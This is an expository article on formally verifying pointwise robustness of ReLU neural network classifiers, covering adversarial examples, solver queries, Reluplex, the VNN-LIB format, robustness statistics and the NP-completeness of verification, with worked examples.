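# Formal verification of pointwise robustness in neural network classifiers: Reluplex and related methods

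## What does it mean to verify a neural network classifier?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. Engineers have long applied it to hardware and software. A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. One requirement to verify is *pointwise robustness*, which means that the classifier gives every input in a stated region around a given input the same label as that input. A proof of pointwise robustness covers only the given input and its near neighbours, and it does not show that the original label was right.

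### From input to label

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each a list of numbers. The input layer holds the input itself; for a grey-scale image of a handwritten digit that means one number per pixel. Every later layer consists of nodes, also known as neurons. A node multiplies each value in the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, the *bias*, and passes the sum through an *activation function*. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the rule for layer $i$ as

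$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i),$$

where $V_{i-1}$ is the list of values in the previous layer, $W_i$ the table of weights and $B_i$ the list of biases. Training sets the weights and biases. Verification starts afterwards, when those numbers no longer change. The last layer usually has one node per class, without an activation function; its values are the *scores*, and the class with the highest score is the label.

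The ReLU (rectified linear unit) in that formula is the function $\max(0, x)$. When its input is positive, the ReLU is *active* and returns the input unchanged. When its input is negative, it is *inactive* and returns 0. Older networks more often used the *sigmoid*, or logistic function, $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difference matters a good deal for verification because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, while a sigmoid has no straight segment.

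Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0 and 1, and all its biases are 0. The three nodes of the first hidden layer (a hidden layer is any layer between input and output) compute the sums

$$4x_1 + x_2, \qquad -2x_2, \qquad -x_1 + x_2.$$

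On the input $(0, 1)$ these come to 1, −2 and 1. The middle ReLU is inactive, so the layer passes on $h = (1, 0, 1)$. The next layer's weights combine these values into

$$s_1 = 2h_1 - 7h_2 + h_3, \quad s_2 = 3h_1 + 6h_2 - 5h_3, \quad s_3 = -h_1 + 4h_2 + 9h_3,$$

which gives 3, −2 and 8. The survey's network continues from there to an output layer. If one cuts it off at this point and reads the three sums as scores, the input $(0, 1)$ gets the label "class 3". This cut-down network will serve again below.

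### Adversarial examples

Interest in robustness grew sharply after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that changes a person can hardly see could make image classifiers fail. The researchers searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and they found one for every network and image they tried. They named the altered images *adversarial examples*. Here the term refers slightly more narrowly to an input inside the stated region that the classifier labels differently from the original.

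The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. They then moved every value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, in the direction that would increase the error. The altered photograph looks the same as the original. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, according to the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

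Goodfellow and colleagues offer a simple arithmetic explanation for why small changes to an input can have a large effect on a network's output. If every input to a weighted sum shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. For an image, the change to each pixel stays at $\epsilon$, but the effect on the sum grows with the number of pixels. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

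### What testing leaves open

Testing randomly altered copies of an image is a poor way to check robustness, because a network can classify them all correctly and still fail on smaller adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid nodes. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images, but adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 made the network misclassify every one of them.

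An *attack*, an algorithm that deliberately searches for adversarial examples, does far better. If it finds one, the network is not robust at that input, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the altered image and seeing the label change. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness. Defensive distillation, a method of training networks to resist attack, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then introduced three new attacks that succeeded against distilled networks every time, finding adversarial examples that the earlier attacks had missed.

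Testing every possible input is not feasible either. A digit image from the MNIST collection has 784 pixels. If each pixel can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are $3^{784}$ possible images, roughly $10^{374}$. Where inputs are real numbers, such as a speed or an angle, the number is infinite. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, call exhaustive testing "untenable" for this reason and note that sampling can give only a probabilistic guarantee. Earlier certification work on collision-avoidance systems for unmanned aircraft used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judge this insufficient for a neural network version, because a fault could lie between the tested points.

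### Queries and verdicts

A verifier treats the input as an unknown instead of trying individual inputs. It encodes the conditions for an adversarial example as constraints: the input lies in the region, every node's value satisfies that node's equation, and some other class scores at least as high as the original one. Together, these constraints form a *query*, and the verifier must determine whether any set of values satisfies all of them.

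The query describes a failure of the property. If any numbers satisfy the query, the verdict is SAT (satisfiable), and those numbers include a counterexample. If none do, the verdict is UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the property holds. Counterintuitively, UNSAT is the desired result. Later tools keep this convention. For example, the verifier in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) builds on a search that returns "unsat" when it has proved the property.

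The small network from above shows how one calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. Start from $(0, 1)$, labelled class 3, and let each coordinate move by at most 0.1 without leaving the range from 0 to 1. Then $x_1$ lies between 0 and 0.1, and $x_2$ between 0.9 and 1. Everywhere in that square the sum $4x_1 + x_2$ is positive, $-2x_2$ is negative and $-x_1 + x_2$ is positive, so no ReLU changes state. Substituting the active sums into the next layer gives

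$$s_1 = 7x_1 + 3x_2, \qquad s_2 = 17x_1 - 2x_2, \qquad s_3 = -13x_1 + 8x_2.$$

For class 1 to score at least as high as class 3, $7x_1 + 3x_2$ must be at least $-13x_1 + 8x_2$, which simplifies to $4x_1 \ge x_2$. This is impossible because $4x_1$ is at most 0.4 and $x_2$ is at least 0.9. Class 2 would need $3x_1 \ge x_2$, which is also impossible. The result is UNSAT, which proves that every point of the square gets the label class 3 without running the network on any of them.

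If the coordinates can instead move by up to 0.25, the larger square contains the point $(0.25, 0.75)$, whose scores are 4, 2.75 and 2.75. The classifier labels this point class 1, so the verdict is SAT and the point is an adversarial example.

A verifier is *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every query in the class it accepts. Neither implies the other. A program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound, since it would never report a false proof, but it would settle none of them. A program that tried a million random points and then declared the network robust would not be sound, as the digit classifier above shows. Even a complete verifier may take too long on a hard query to be practical.

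A SAT verdict is also easier to check than an UNSAT verdict. Anyone can confirm SAT by running the network once on the counterexample. An UNSAT verdict provides no input to test, so accepting it means trusting the verifier's reasoning and arithmetic.

### Linear programs

The hand calculation worked because everything in it was linear. A *linear program* is the general form of such a problem. It consists of real-valued unknowns, a list of constraints (equations and inequalities in which each unknown appears only multiplied by a constant), and a linear expression to maximize or minimize. A verifier often omits the expression and checks only whether any values satisfy the constraints. The *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear programs, does this by adjusting the unknowns step by step until all the constraints hold or it finds that they cannot. It works well in practice on problems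 far too large to solve by hand.

A network of any size fits this form once we fix the state of every ReLU. An active ReLU copies its input and an inactive one outputs 0, and both operations are linear. Weighted sums are also linear, and composing linear functions gives another linear function (strictly, linear plus a constant, because of the biases). The scores are therefore linear functions of the input, as $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ were above. The requirement that each ReLU be in its assumed state is also a linear inequality. In the small network, for example, the third hidden node is active exactly when $x_2 \ge x_1$.

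However, the nodes' states are fixed only within part of the input space. If a region contains points on both sides of the line $x_1 = x_2$, the third node is active in one part of the region and inactive in the other, so a single linear program cannot describe the network exactly over the whole region. The verifier needs a way to handle both cases.

### SMT solvers

An *SMT solver* (for satisfiability modulo theories) takes a formula that joins arithmetic constraints with "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether some assignment of values to its variables makes it true. Such a formula can express a ReLU with input $x$ and output $y$ as ($x \ge 0$ and $y = x$) or ($x < 0$ and $y = 0$).

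Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, illustrate the usual procedure with the formula

$$x \ge y \;\text{ and }\; (y > 0 \text{ or } x > 0) \;\text{ and }\; y \le 0.$$

The solver first replaces the arithmetic conditions with true-or-false variables. It writes $A$ for $x \ge y$, $B$ for $y > 0$ and $C$ for $x > 0$, so the last condition, $y \le 0$, becomes "not $B$". The formula is now $A$ and ($B$ or $C$) and not $B$. A *SAT solver*, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying such a formula, finds that $A$ and $C$ must be true and $B$ false. A *theory solver*, which handles the arithmetic, then checks whether $x \ge y$, $x > 0$ and $y \le 0$ can hold together. They can, for instance with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so the formula is satisfiable.

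If the arithmetic is contradictory, the theory solver returns an explanation of the conflict. The SAT solver adds this explanation as a new rule and looks for another true-or-false assignment. The loop ends when an assignment passes the arithmetic check or when no assignments remain. A good explanation can rule out many assignments at once, so the solver may not have to try them all. For networks, the true-or-false choices correspond to ReLU states, and the arithmetic that remains once they are fixed is a linear program.

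### Three early methods

Attempts to verify neural networks rigorously go back to the early 2000s, mostly for avionics, but a survey by Leofante and colleagues treats the 2010 work of Pulina and Tacchella as the seminal contribution. That judgement warrants some caution because Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote the survey. Their 2010 method applies to networks with sigmoid activations. It replaces each sigmoid with a coarse approximation that a solver can handle, then refines the approximation whenever the solver reports a false alarm.

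In October 2016, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, addressed image classifiers of a practical size. Their method divides the region around an image into a finite set of steps and searches these exhaustively, layer by layer. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues released in February 2017, works directly on the continuous region by extending the simplex method to handle ReLUs. It assumes that a ReLU is active or inactive only when other operations have failed to determine which.

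## How is pointwise robustness written as a question a solver can answer?

Before a verifier can look for an adversarial example, its user has to fix the perturbation region and say exactly what counts as a failure. Katz and colleagues do both in one definition. A network is *δ-locally robust* at an input $x$ if it gives the same label as $x$ to every input $x'$ with

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \delta.$$

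The left-hand side is the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. The region is therefore a box centred on $x$ that extends δ in both directions along every axis. For an image, each pixel's value can change by up to δ, independently of the others.

Pointwise robustness is also called local robustness. The condition for keeping "the same label" depends on how the network's scores determine the label. In the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues tested, the label is the output with the lowest score, so the same output must have the lowest score throughout the box. The examples below use the more common convention, in which the label is the output with the highest score.

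For a chosen δ, the definition gives a yes or a no. If the answer is yes, it is also yes for every smaller δ, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. Each input therefore has a single threshold, its *robust radius*:

$$\rho(x) = \inf\{\delta \ge 0 : \text{the network is not } \delta\text{-locally robust at } x\}.$$

The infimum (inf) is the greatest number that no member of the set falls below. The set may have no minimum. For example, if two classes tie exactly at distance $\rho(x)$ and the tie goes to the original label, the label changes only at distances strictly greater than $\rho(x)$.

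### A radius worked out by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two ReLU nodes,

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2).$$

The network has two classes, with scores $A = 1 + h_2$ and $B = h_1$. At the input $(0.5, 0)$ both nodes return 0.5, so $A$ is 1.5, $B$ is 0.5 and the label is A. The *margin* is the score of the original class minus the score of the other class, here $1 + h_2 - h_1$. The label stays A as long as the margin is above zero. The problem is to find the smallest margin possible when each input coordinate changes by at most δ.

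The answer depends on which ReLUs are active:

- If both are active, the margin is $1 + (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2) = 1 - 2x_2$. In the box, $x_2$ is at most δ, so the margin is at least $1 - 2\delta$.
- If $h_1$ is inactive, the margin is $1 + h_2$, which is at least 1.
- If only $h_1$ is active, the margin is $1 - (x_1 + x_2)$. An inactive $h_2$ means that $x_1 \le x_2$, and $x_2$ is at most δ, so $x_1 + x_2$ is at most $2\delta$. The margin is again at least $1 - 2\delta$.

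The margin equals $1 - 2\delta$ at the point $(0.5 + \delta, \delta)$, where both nodes are active, so $1 - 2\delta$ is its exact minimum over the box. This minimum reaches zero at $\delta = 0.5$, which is the robust radius. At that distance B can tie but not win, for example at $(0.5, 0.5)$, where both classes score 1. Any larger box contains points where B wins.

Up to $\delta = 0.25$, neither ReLU can change state inside the box, so the solver would only need to check the first case. For larger $\delta$, the box crosses the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the solver has to rule out the other cases too.

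A verifier can bracket the radius by *binary search* for networks of useful size, which are too large for this algebra. It starts with one δ at which the property holds and one at which it fails, then tests the midpoint and keeps the half in which the property changes from holding to failing. In the example, suppose the search starts with 0 and 0.6. The query at 0.3 is UNSAT, since the lowest margin there is 0.4. The query at 0.45 is also UNSAT, the one at 0.525 is SAT and the one at 0.4875 is UNSAT. After these four queries, the radius must lie between 0.4875 and 0.525, and each further query halves that interval.

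Katz and colleagues propose this procedure for approximating the radius to any desired precision. For one of the inputs they tested, Reluplex proved robustness at $\delta = 0.025$ and found an adversarial example at 0.05, so the radius lies between those values. Ten more queries would narrow that gap to about 0.00002. If the verifier runs out of time at a midpoint, however, that query does not show which half to keep.

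### L1, L2 and L∞

L∞ is one of three common ways to measure the size of a change. If $d = x' - x$ is the list of changes to the $n$ coordinates, then

$$\|d\|_1 = \sum_i |d_i|, \qquad \|d\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}, \qquad \|d\|_\infty = \max_i |d_i|.$$

The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. On a digit image with 784 pixels valued between 0 and 1, changing one pixel from black to white has size 1 in all three norms. Raising every pixel by 0.01 has size 7.84 in L1, 0.28 in L2 and 0.01 in L∞. An L∞ limit therefore lets every pixel change slightly but prevents any from changing a lot. An L1 limit can allow large changes to a few pixels, but small changes to many pixels can quickly exceed it.

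For the same δ, the L∞ region contains the L2 region, which contains the L1 region. A proof for the L∞ region therefore covers the other two, but a proof for the L1 region leaves most of the L∞ region unverified.

The norm also affects how easily the region can be written as linear constraints. An L∞ box needs only a lower and an upper bound for each input. An L1 region needs one extra unknown per input, $t_i$, with the constraints $t_i \ge d_i$, $t_i \ge -d_i$ and $\sum_i t_i \le \delta$, all of which are linear. The L2 region has a curved surface, which a finite number of linear constraints can only approximate.

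Where the network is linear, each of the three radii is the margin $m$ at $x$ divided by a norm of $w$, where $w_i$ is the change in the margin per unit change in coordinate $i$. The most damaging L∞ change moves every coordinate by δ in the harmful direction and lowers the margin by $\delta \sum_i |w_i|$, so the radius is $m / \sum_i |w_i|$. For L2 the divisor is $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, and for L1 it is the largest $|w_i|$. These formulas hold as long as no ReLU changes state before the margin reaches zero.

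In the two-input network, the margin near $(0.5, 0)$ depends only on $x_2$, so all three divisors equal 2 and all three radii equal 0.5. Near $(0, 0.5)$ the margin is $1 - x_1 - x_2$, which depends equally on both coordinates and equals 0.5 at the point itself. The L∞ radius there is 0.25, the L2 radius about 0.35 and the L1 radius 0.5, so a radius means little unless its norm is stated.

A region can also be defined without a norm. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) mentions the set of all rotations of an image, and Huang and colleagues build their regions from manipulations the user chooses. Whether any norm measures the changes that matter in practice is a separate problem, discussed near the end.

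### One query per rival class

The query states the negation of the property. If $c$ is the original label and $s_k$ is the score of class $k$, the solver has to find an $x'$ such that

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \big(s_k(x') \ge s_c(x') \text{ for some class } k \ne c\big).$$

The words "for some class" make the second part a *disjunction*, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. A verifier can handle the whole disjunction in one query or split it into one query per rival class. For a digit classifier with ten classes, splitting gives nine queries. If any of them is SAT, the network is not robust at that point, and the verifier can skip the rest. To prove robustness, all nine must be UNSAT. The hand calculation on the three-class network in the previous section used this split, ruling out class 1 and then class 2.

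The rival class in a query does not have to win, because if a third class scores higher than both, the input has still lost its original label. The query also counts ties as failures. UNSAT still guarantees that the label never changes, but a SAT result may be only a tie that the running program would resolve in favour of the original label, as happens in the two-input network at exactly $\delta = 0.5$.

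Another kind of requirement bounds the output values, as in Pulina and Tacchella's work, described later. This requirement changes the condition on the outputs but not the input region.

### The VNN-LIB format

Verifiers need a common file format if several of them are to answer the same query. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, describe the usual one. Its first version combines two existing formats. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format for moving trained models between software packages, holds the network. SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, holds the property. For the two-input network with $\delta = 0.4$, the property file would first declare four real-valued variables, one for each input and each score, and then list the constraints on them:

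```
(assert (>= X_0 0.1))
(assert (<= X_0 0.9))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.4))
(assert (<= X_1 0.4))

(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

`X_0` and `X_1` are the inputs, numbered from zero, and `Y_0` and `Y_1` are the scores of A and B. SMT-LIB puts the operator first, so the last line means that B scores at least as high as A. All the assertions must hold together. The correct verdict is UNSAT, because the margin in this box never falls below 0.2. With a third class, the last line would become a disjunction:

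```
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

That last condition is easy to write in the wrong direction because conventions differ. Demarchi and colleagues present a property as a *pre-condition*, which bounds the inputs, and a *post-condition*, which describes the safe outputs. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the files in this annual competition of verification tools instead describe counterexamples, as the queries above do. If a user wrote the desired condition, `(>= Y_0 Y_1)`, into the file above, the original input would satisfy it, and a competition tool would report a robust network as faulty.

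Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, point out that the first version of VNN-LIB also had no formal grammar and that solvers had implemented incompatible variants. Users could not state whether the numbers were real numbers or the rounded floating-point numbers on which networks usually run, a difference that affects how far a verdict can be trusted. Version 2.0 has a precise grammar, in which each query first declares the network, with the numeric type and dimensions of its inputs and outputs, and then lists the assertions. The network stays in a separate ONNX file, so that a tool can verify the same file that will run.

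### Measuring robustness over many inputs

A single radius describes a single input. To compare whole networks, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, define two statistics over the distribution $D$ from which inputs come. (They use the term "pointwise robustness" for the radius $\rho(x)$ itself, rather than for the yes-or-no property.) The *adversarial frequency* is the probability that an input has a radius no larger than a chosen threshold δ:

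$$\phi(\delta) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\rho(x) \le \delta].$$

The *adversarial severity* is the average radius of the inputs that fall under the threshold:

$$\mu(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\rho(x) \mid \rho(x) \le \delta].$$

In practice, frequency and severity are both averages over a test set. If three test images have radii of 4, 14 and 50 grey levels and the threshold is 20, the frequency is two thirds and the severity is 9, the mean of the two radii below the threshold. The name "severity" is misleading because a smaller value is worse, since adversarial examples then lie closer to the original images. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important and use severity mainly to separate networks with similar frequencies.

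Both statistics need the radius at many inputs, and computing it exactly is usually intractable. The obstacle is the choice between two states at every ReLU. Bastani and colleagues avoid the choice by staying in the part of the input space where every ReLU keeps the state it has at the original input. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the input $x$ and record the state of every ReLU.
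2. Add constraints that fix those states. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the outputs of active and inactive ReLUs, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)
3. Require the class that came second at $x$ to score at least as high as every other class.
4. Find the smallest $t$ for which some $x'$ meets these conditions with every coordinate within $t$ of its original value.

With the states fixed, this is a linear program. To solve it faster, the researchers start with the equations alone and add an inequality only when the current solution violates it. This cuts the time for one input to their digit network from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

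At $(0.5, 0)$ in the two-input network, the method gives the right answer. Both ReLUs are active, and the nearest tie in the region where they stay active is at $(0.5, 0.5)$, so $t = 0.5$. At $(-0.1, 0)$, both ReLUs are inactive. The scores are constant throughout the region where they stay inactive, with $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, so the linear program has no solution. But the point $(0.45, 0.55)$ gives a tie at a distance of 0.55, and B wins just beyond it. The restricted search excludes that point because reaching it requires $h_1$ to become active.

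Because of this restriction, the method misses every adversarial example on the far side of a ReLU's switching point. It also misses those that the network assigns to any class other than the runner-up. These omissions can make the estimated radius too large and the estimated frequency too low, but never the reverse. Any adversarial example the linear program finds is genuine, but failing to find one proves nothing about the rest of the box, so in this respect the method is more like an attack than a verifier.

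Katz and colleagues also point out a difficulty when a ReLU's input at $x$ is exactly zero. Bastani and colleagues' rule still assigns such a ReLU to one state, so the calculation can proceed. But it then excludes inputs on the other side of the switching point, however close they are to $x$.

Even with these gaps, the linear program found far more adversarial examples than the earlier search algorithm of Szegedy and colleagues. Bastani and colleagues compared the two on LeNet, a digit classifier with 99.08% accuracy, with the threshold set at 20 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. The estimated adversarial frequency was 7.15% with the linear program and 1.32% with the search algorithm. Neither method can overstate the frequency, so the higher estimate is closer to the true value.

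The researchers then trained LeNet further on adversarial examples for two rounds. Training on examples from the older search lowered the frequency from 1.32% to 0.99% as measured by that search, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% as measured by the linear program, so the network had mostly learned to resist the algorithm that supplied its training examples. Training on examples from the linear program lowered the frequency to 5.03% as measured by the linear program and to 1.12% as measured by the older search.

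Results were much worse on a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The linear program found adversarial examples within the threshold for 61.5% of the test images, at an average distance of only 2.82 levels. One round of further training lowered that share to 59.6%.

In the experiments, rounding the linear program's solutions often destroyed the adversarial effect, because the program treats pixels as real numbers while stored images hold whole numbers. For the training examples, the researchers therefore required the wrong class to lead by at least 3.0 in score. When a verifier treats pixels as real numbers, an UNSAT verdict covers every whole-number image in the box, but a SAT verdict may be based on an input that no image file can hold.

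### Local and global robustness

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) uses "global robustness" for adversarial frequency and severity, which summarize local results over a distribution. Katz and colleagues use the term for a stricter requirement that applies to all inputs at once.

Requiring δ-local robustness at every input would rule out every useful classifier whose input space is *connected*, meaning roughly that it is all in one piece, as a box or the whole plane is. If the label never changes within a distance δ of any input, then we can walk in a straight line between any two inputs in a box, in steps no longer than δ, without the label changing. The classifier therefore gives every input in the box the same label.

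A smaller δ only means more steps, and letting δ vary from input to input does not help. If every input had a positive robust radius, the inputs with a given label would form an *open set*, meaning that all points close enough to a point in the set are also in the set. A connected space cannot be divided into two or more non-empty, non-overlapping open sets, so only one label could occur. Every classifier that assigns at least two labels on a connected space therefore has inputs with a robust radius of zero. These inputs lie on the *decision boundary*, where the label changes, and inputs close to the boundary have small radii.

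The argument fails if the allowed inputs fall into separate pieces more than δ apart. A classifier could then be robust at every allowed input and still assign different labels to different pieces.

To avoid the problem, Katz and colleagues compare scores instead of labels. They take two copies of the network and give them separate inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which is now a whole list of numbers. Whenever $\|x_1 - x_2\|_\infty \le \delta$, the two values $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the copies give to the same output must satisfy

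$$|p_1 - p_2| \le \epsilon.$$

If this holds for every output, the network is *ε-globally-robust*. Scores can change gradually across a decision boundary, so a classifier with several labels can be globally robust. In the two-input example, moving each coordinate by at most δ changes $h_1$ and $h_2$ by at most $2\delta$ each, so the network is globally robust over the whole plane with $\epsilon = 2\delta$, even though its label changes from A to B between $(0.5, 0.45)$ and $(0.5, 0.55)$.

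A global result also proves local robustness at any input where the margin exceeds $2\epsilon$. Within distance δ of that input, the original class's score can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε, so the original class keeps its lead. This guarantee may be weak. At $(0.5, 0)$ the margin is 1 and ε is $2\delta$, so it proves robustness only for δ below 0.25, half the true radius.

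Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB lets users write such a query directly by declaring two networks and marking the second as `equal-to` the first, to show that both are the same model. Users of the first version had to merge the two copies into one network file, and Roy and colleagues note that this prevented solvers from reusing results about one copy for the other.

Global queries are much harder than local ones. A global query uses two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and its inputs range over the whole domain instead of a small box, so the solver can determine the state of fewer ReLUs in advance. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

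## Why is an exact answer hard to compute?

An *activation pattern* lists, for every ReLU in a network, whether it is active or inactive. A single linear program settles the query for any one pattern, but $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ patterns. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A computer that solved a billion linear programs per second would need more than $10^{73}$ years to try them all. Katz and colleagues report that this growth also occurs in practice when an SMT solver treats each ReLU as an "or" of two cases, so the approach works only for very small networks.

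### Patterns that never occur

Usually, far fewer than $2^n$ patterns are possible, because many ReLUs cannot change state within a small region. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calculates a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on each ReLU's input over the region. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU is always active, and if $u \le 0$, it is always inactive. Its state is undecided only if $l < 0 < u$.

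In the two-input network from the previous section, neither ReLU is undecided near $(0.5, 0)$ when δ is at most 0.25, so only one pattern is possible. When δ is between 0.25 and 0.5, both are undecided, but they are never inactive together, so three of the four patterns occur. If only 20 of a network's 300 ReLUs are undecided, a verifier has to solve at most $2^{20}$ (about a million) linear programs.

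Some activation patterns are impossible even when the region is the whole input space. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches state along a straight line. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so three of these ReLUs can produce at most seven of the eight patterns. For deeper networks, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the average number of patterns at random initial weights is at most about the number of ReLUs raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. They found similar numbers in experiments during training.

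For 300 ReLUs and the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network, this bound gives $300^5$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$. That is still many linear programs, but far fewer than $10^{90}$. For a digit image with 784 inputs, the bound is far larger than $2^{300}$, so it doesn't help. The bound also applies only to the average, so exceptional networks can have many more patterns.

### P, NP and 3-SAT

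In complexity theory, an algorithm counts as fast if its running time is *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no NP-complete problem has a polynomial algorithm.

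Katz and colleagues argue in an appendix that deciding whether a query about a ReLU network is satisfiable is NP-complete. They place the problem in NP by using a satisfying input as the certificate, which can be checked by running the network on it.

The NP-hardness proof converts any instance of *3-SAT*, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network query with the same answer. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and". Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. A verifier that could answer every network query in polynomial time could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time too.

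### Turning a formula into a network

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Katz and colleagues build the rest from small components, which they call gadgets:

- The negation gadget computes $1 - x$.
- The disjunction gadget handles one clause. If the clause's literals have the values $q_1, q_2, q_3$, it computes $y = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$. The result is 0 if all three literals are 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU makes the result exactly 1, however many of the others are also 1.
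- The conjunction gadget adds up the results for all the clauses. The query requires this sum to equal the number of clauses.

Take the formula

$$(x_1 \text{ or } x_2 \text{ or } x_3) \;\text{ and }\; (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or not } x_2 \text{ or } x_3).$$

Its two disjunction gadgets simplify to

$$y_1 = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3), \qquad y_2 = 1 - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1),$$

and the query asks for $y_1 + y_2 = 2$. The input $(1, 1, 0)$ gives $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0$, because the second clause is false. The input $(1, 0, 0)$ gives 1 for both, so it satisfies the query and the formula.

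However, the inputs are real numbers, and linear constraints cannot restrict a real number to just 0 or 1. Without that restriction, the encoding fails because the query is SAT for every formula. If every input is 0.5, every literal is also 0.5, so the literals in each clause add up to 1.5 and every disjunction gadget returns 1. This happens even for a formula that no assignment satisfies, such as the one containing all eight possible clauses over three variables.

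Katz and colleagues therefore limit each input to the range from 0 to 1 and add a fourth gadget, which computes

$$\max(0,\, \epsilon - x) + \max(0,\, x - 1 + \epsilon)$$

for a very small $\epsilon$. The query requires the result to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. They state that this forces $x$ to lie within $\epsilon$ of 0 or 1, and they loosen the constraint on the final sum to allow for the small error.

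### Two flaws and their repair

The fourth gadget does not do this, as Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $x = 0.5$, both terms are 0, which is an allowed result. In fact, every $x$ from 0 to 1 gives an allowed result, so the gadget excludes nothing and setting every input to 0.5 still satisfies the query. Sälzer and Lange replace it with

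$$\max(0,\, \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0,\, x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$$

and require the result to be 0, which happens only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. With this gadget, the query for the two-clause formula has exactly six solutions, one for each assignment that satisfies the formula. Katz and colleagues repaired the gadget in a different way in the journal version of their paper, according to Sälzer and Lange.

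The other flaw is in the argument for membership in NP. A certificate has to be short, but a real-valued input might need a very large number of digits, and Katz and colleagues give no limit. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern as the certificate, with one bit per ReLU. Checking it requires solving the linear program for that pattern, which takes polynomial time. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) then derives the missing limit from a standard result: if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial size. The original claim of NP-completeness was therefore correct, despite the flaws in its first proof.

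The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. With at most $k$ ReLUs, a verifier needs at most $2^k$ linear programs, so for any fixed $k$ the running time is polynomial in the size of the rest of the network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that a network without non-linear activations needs only one linear program.

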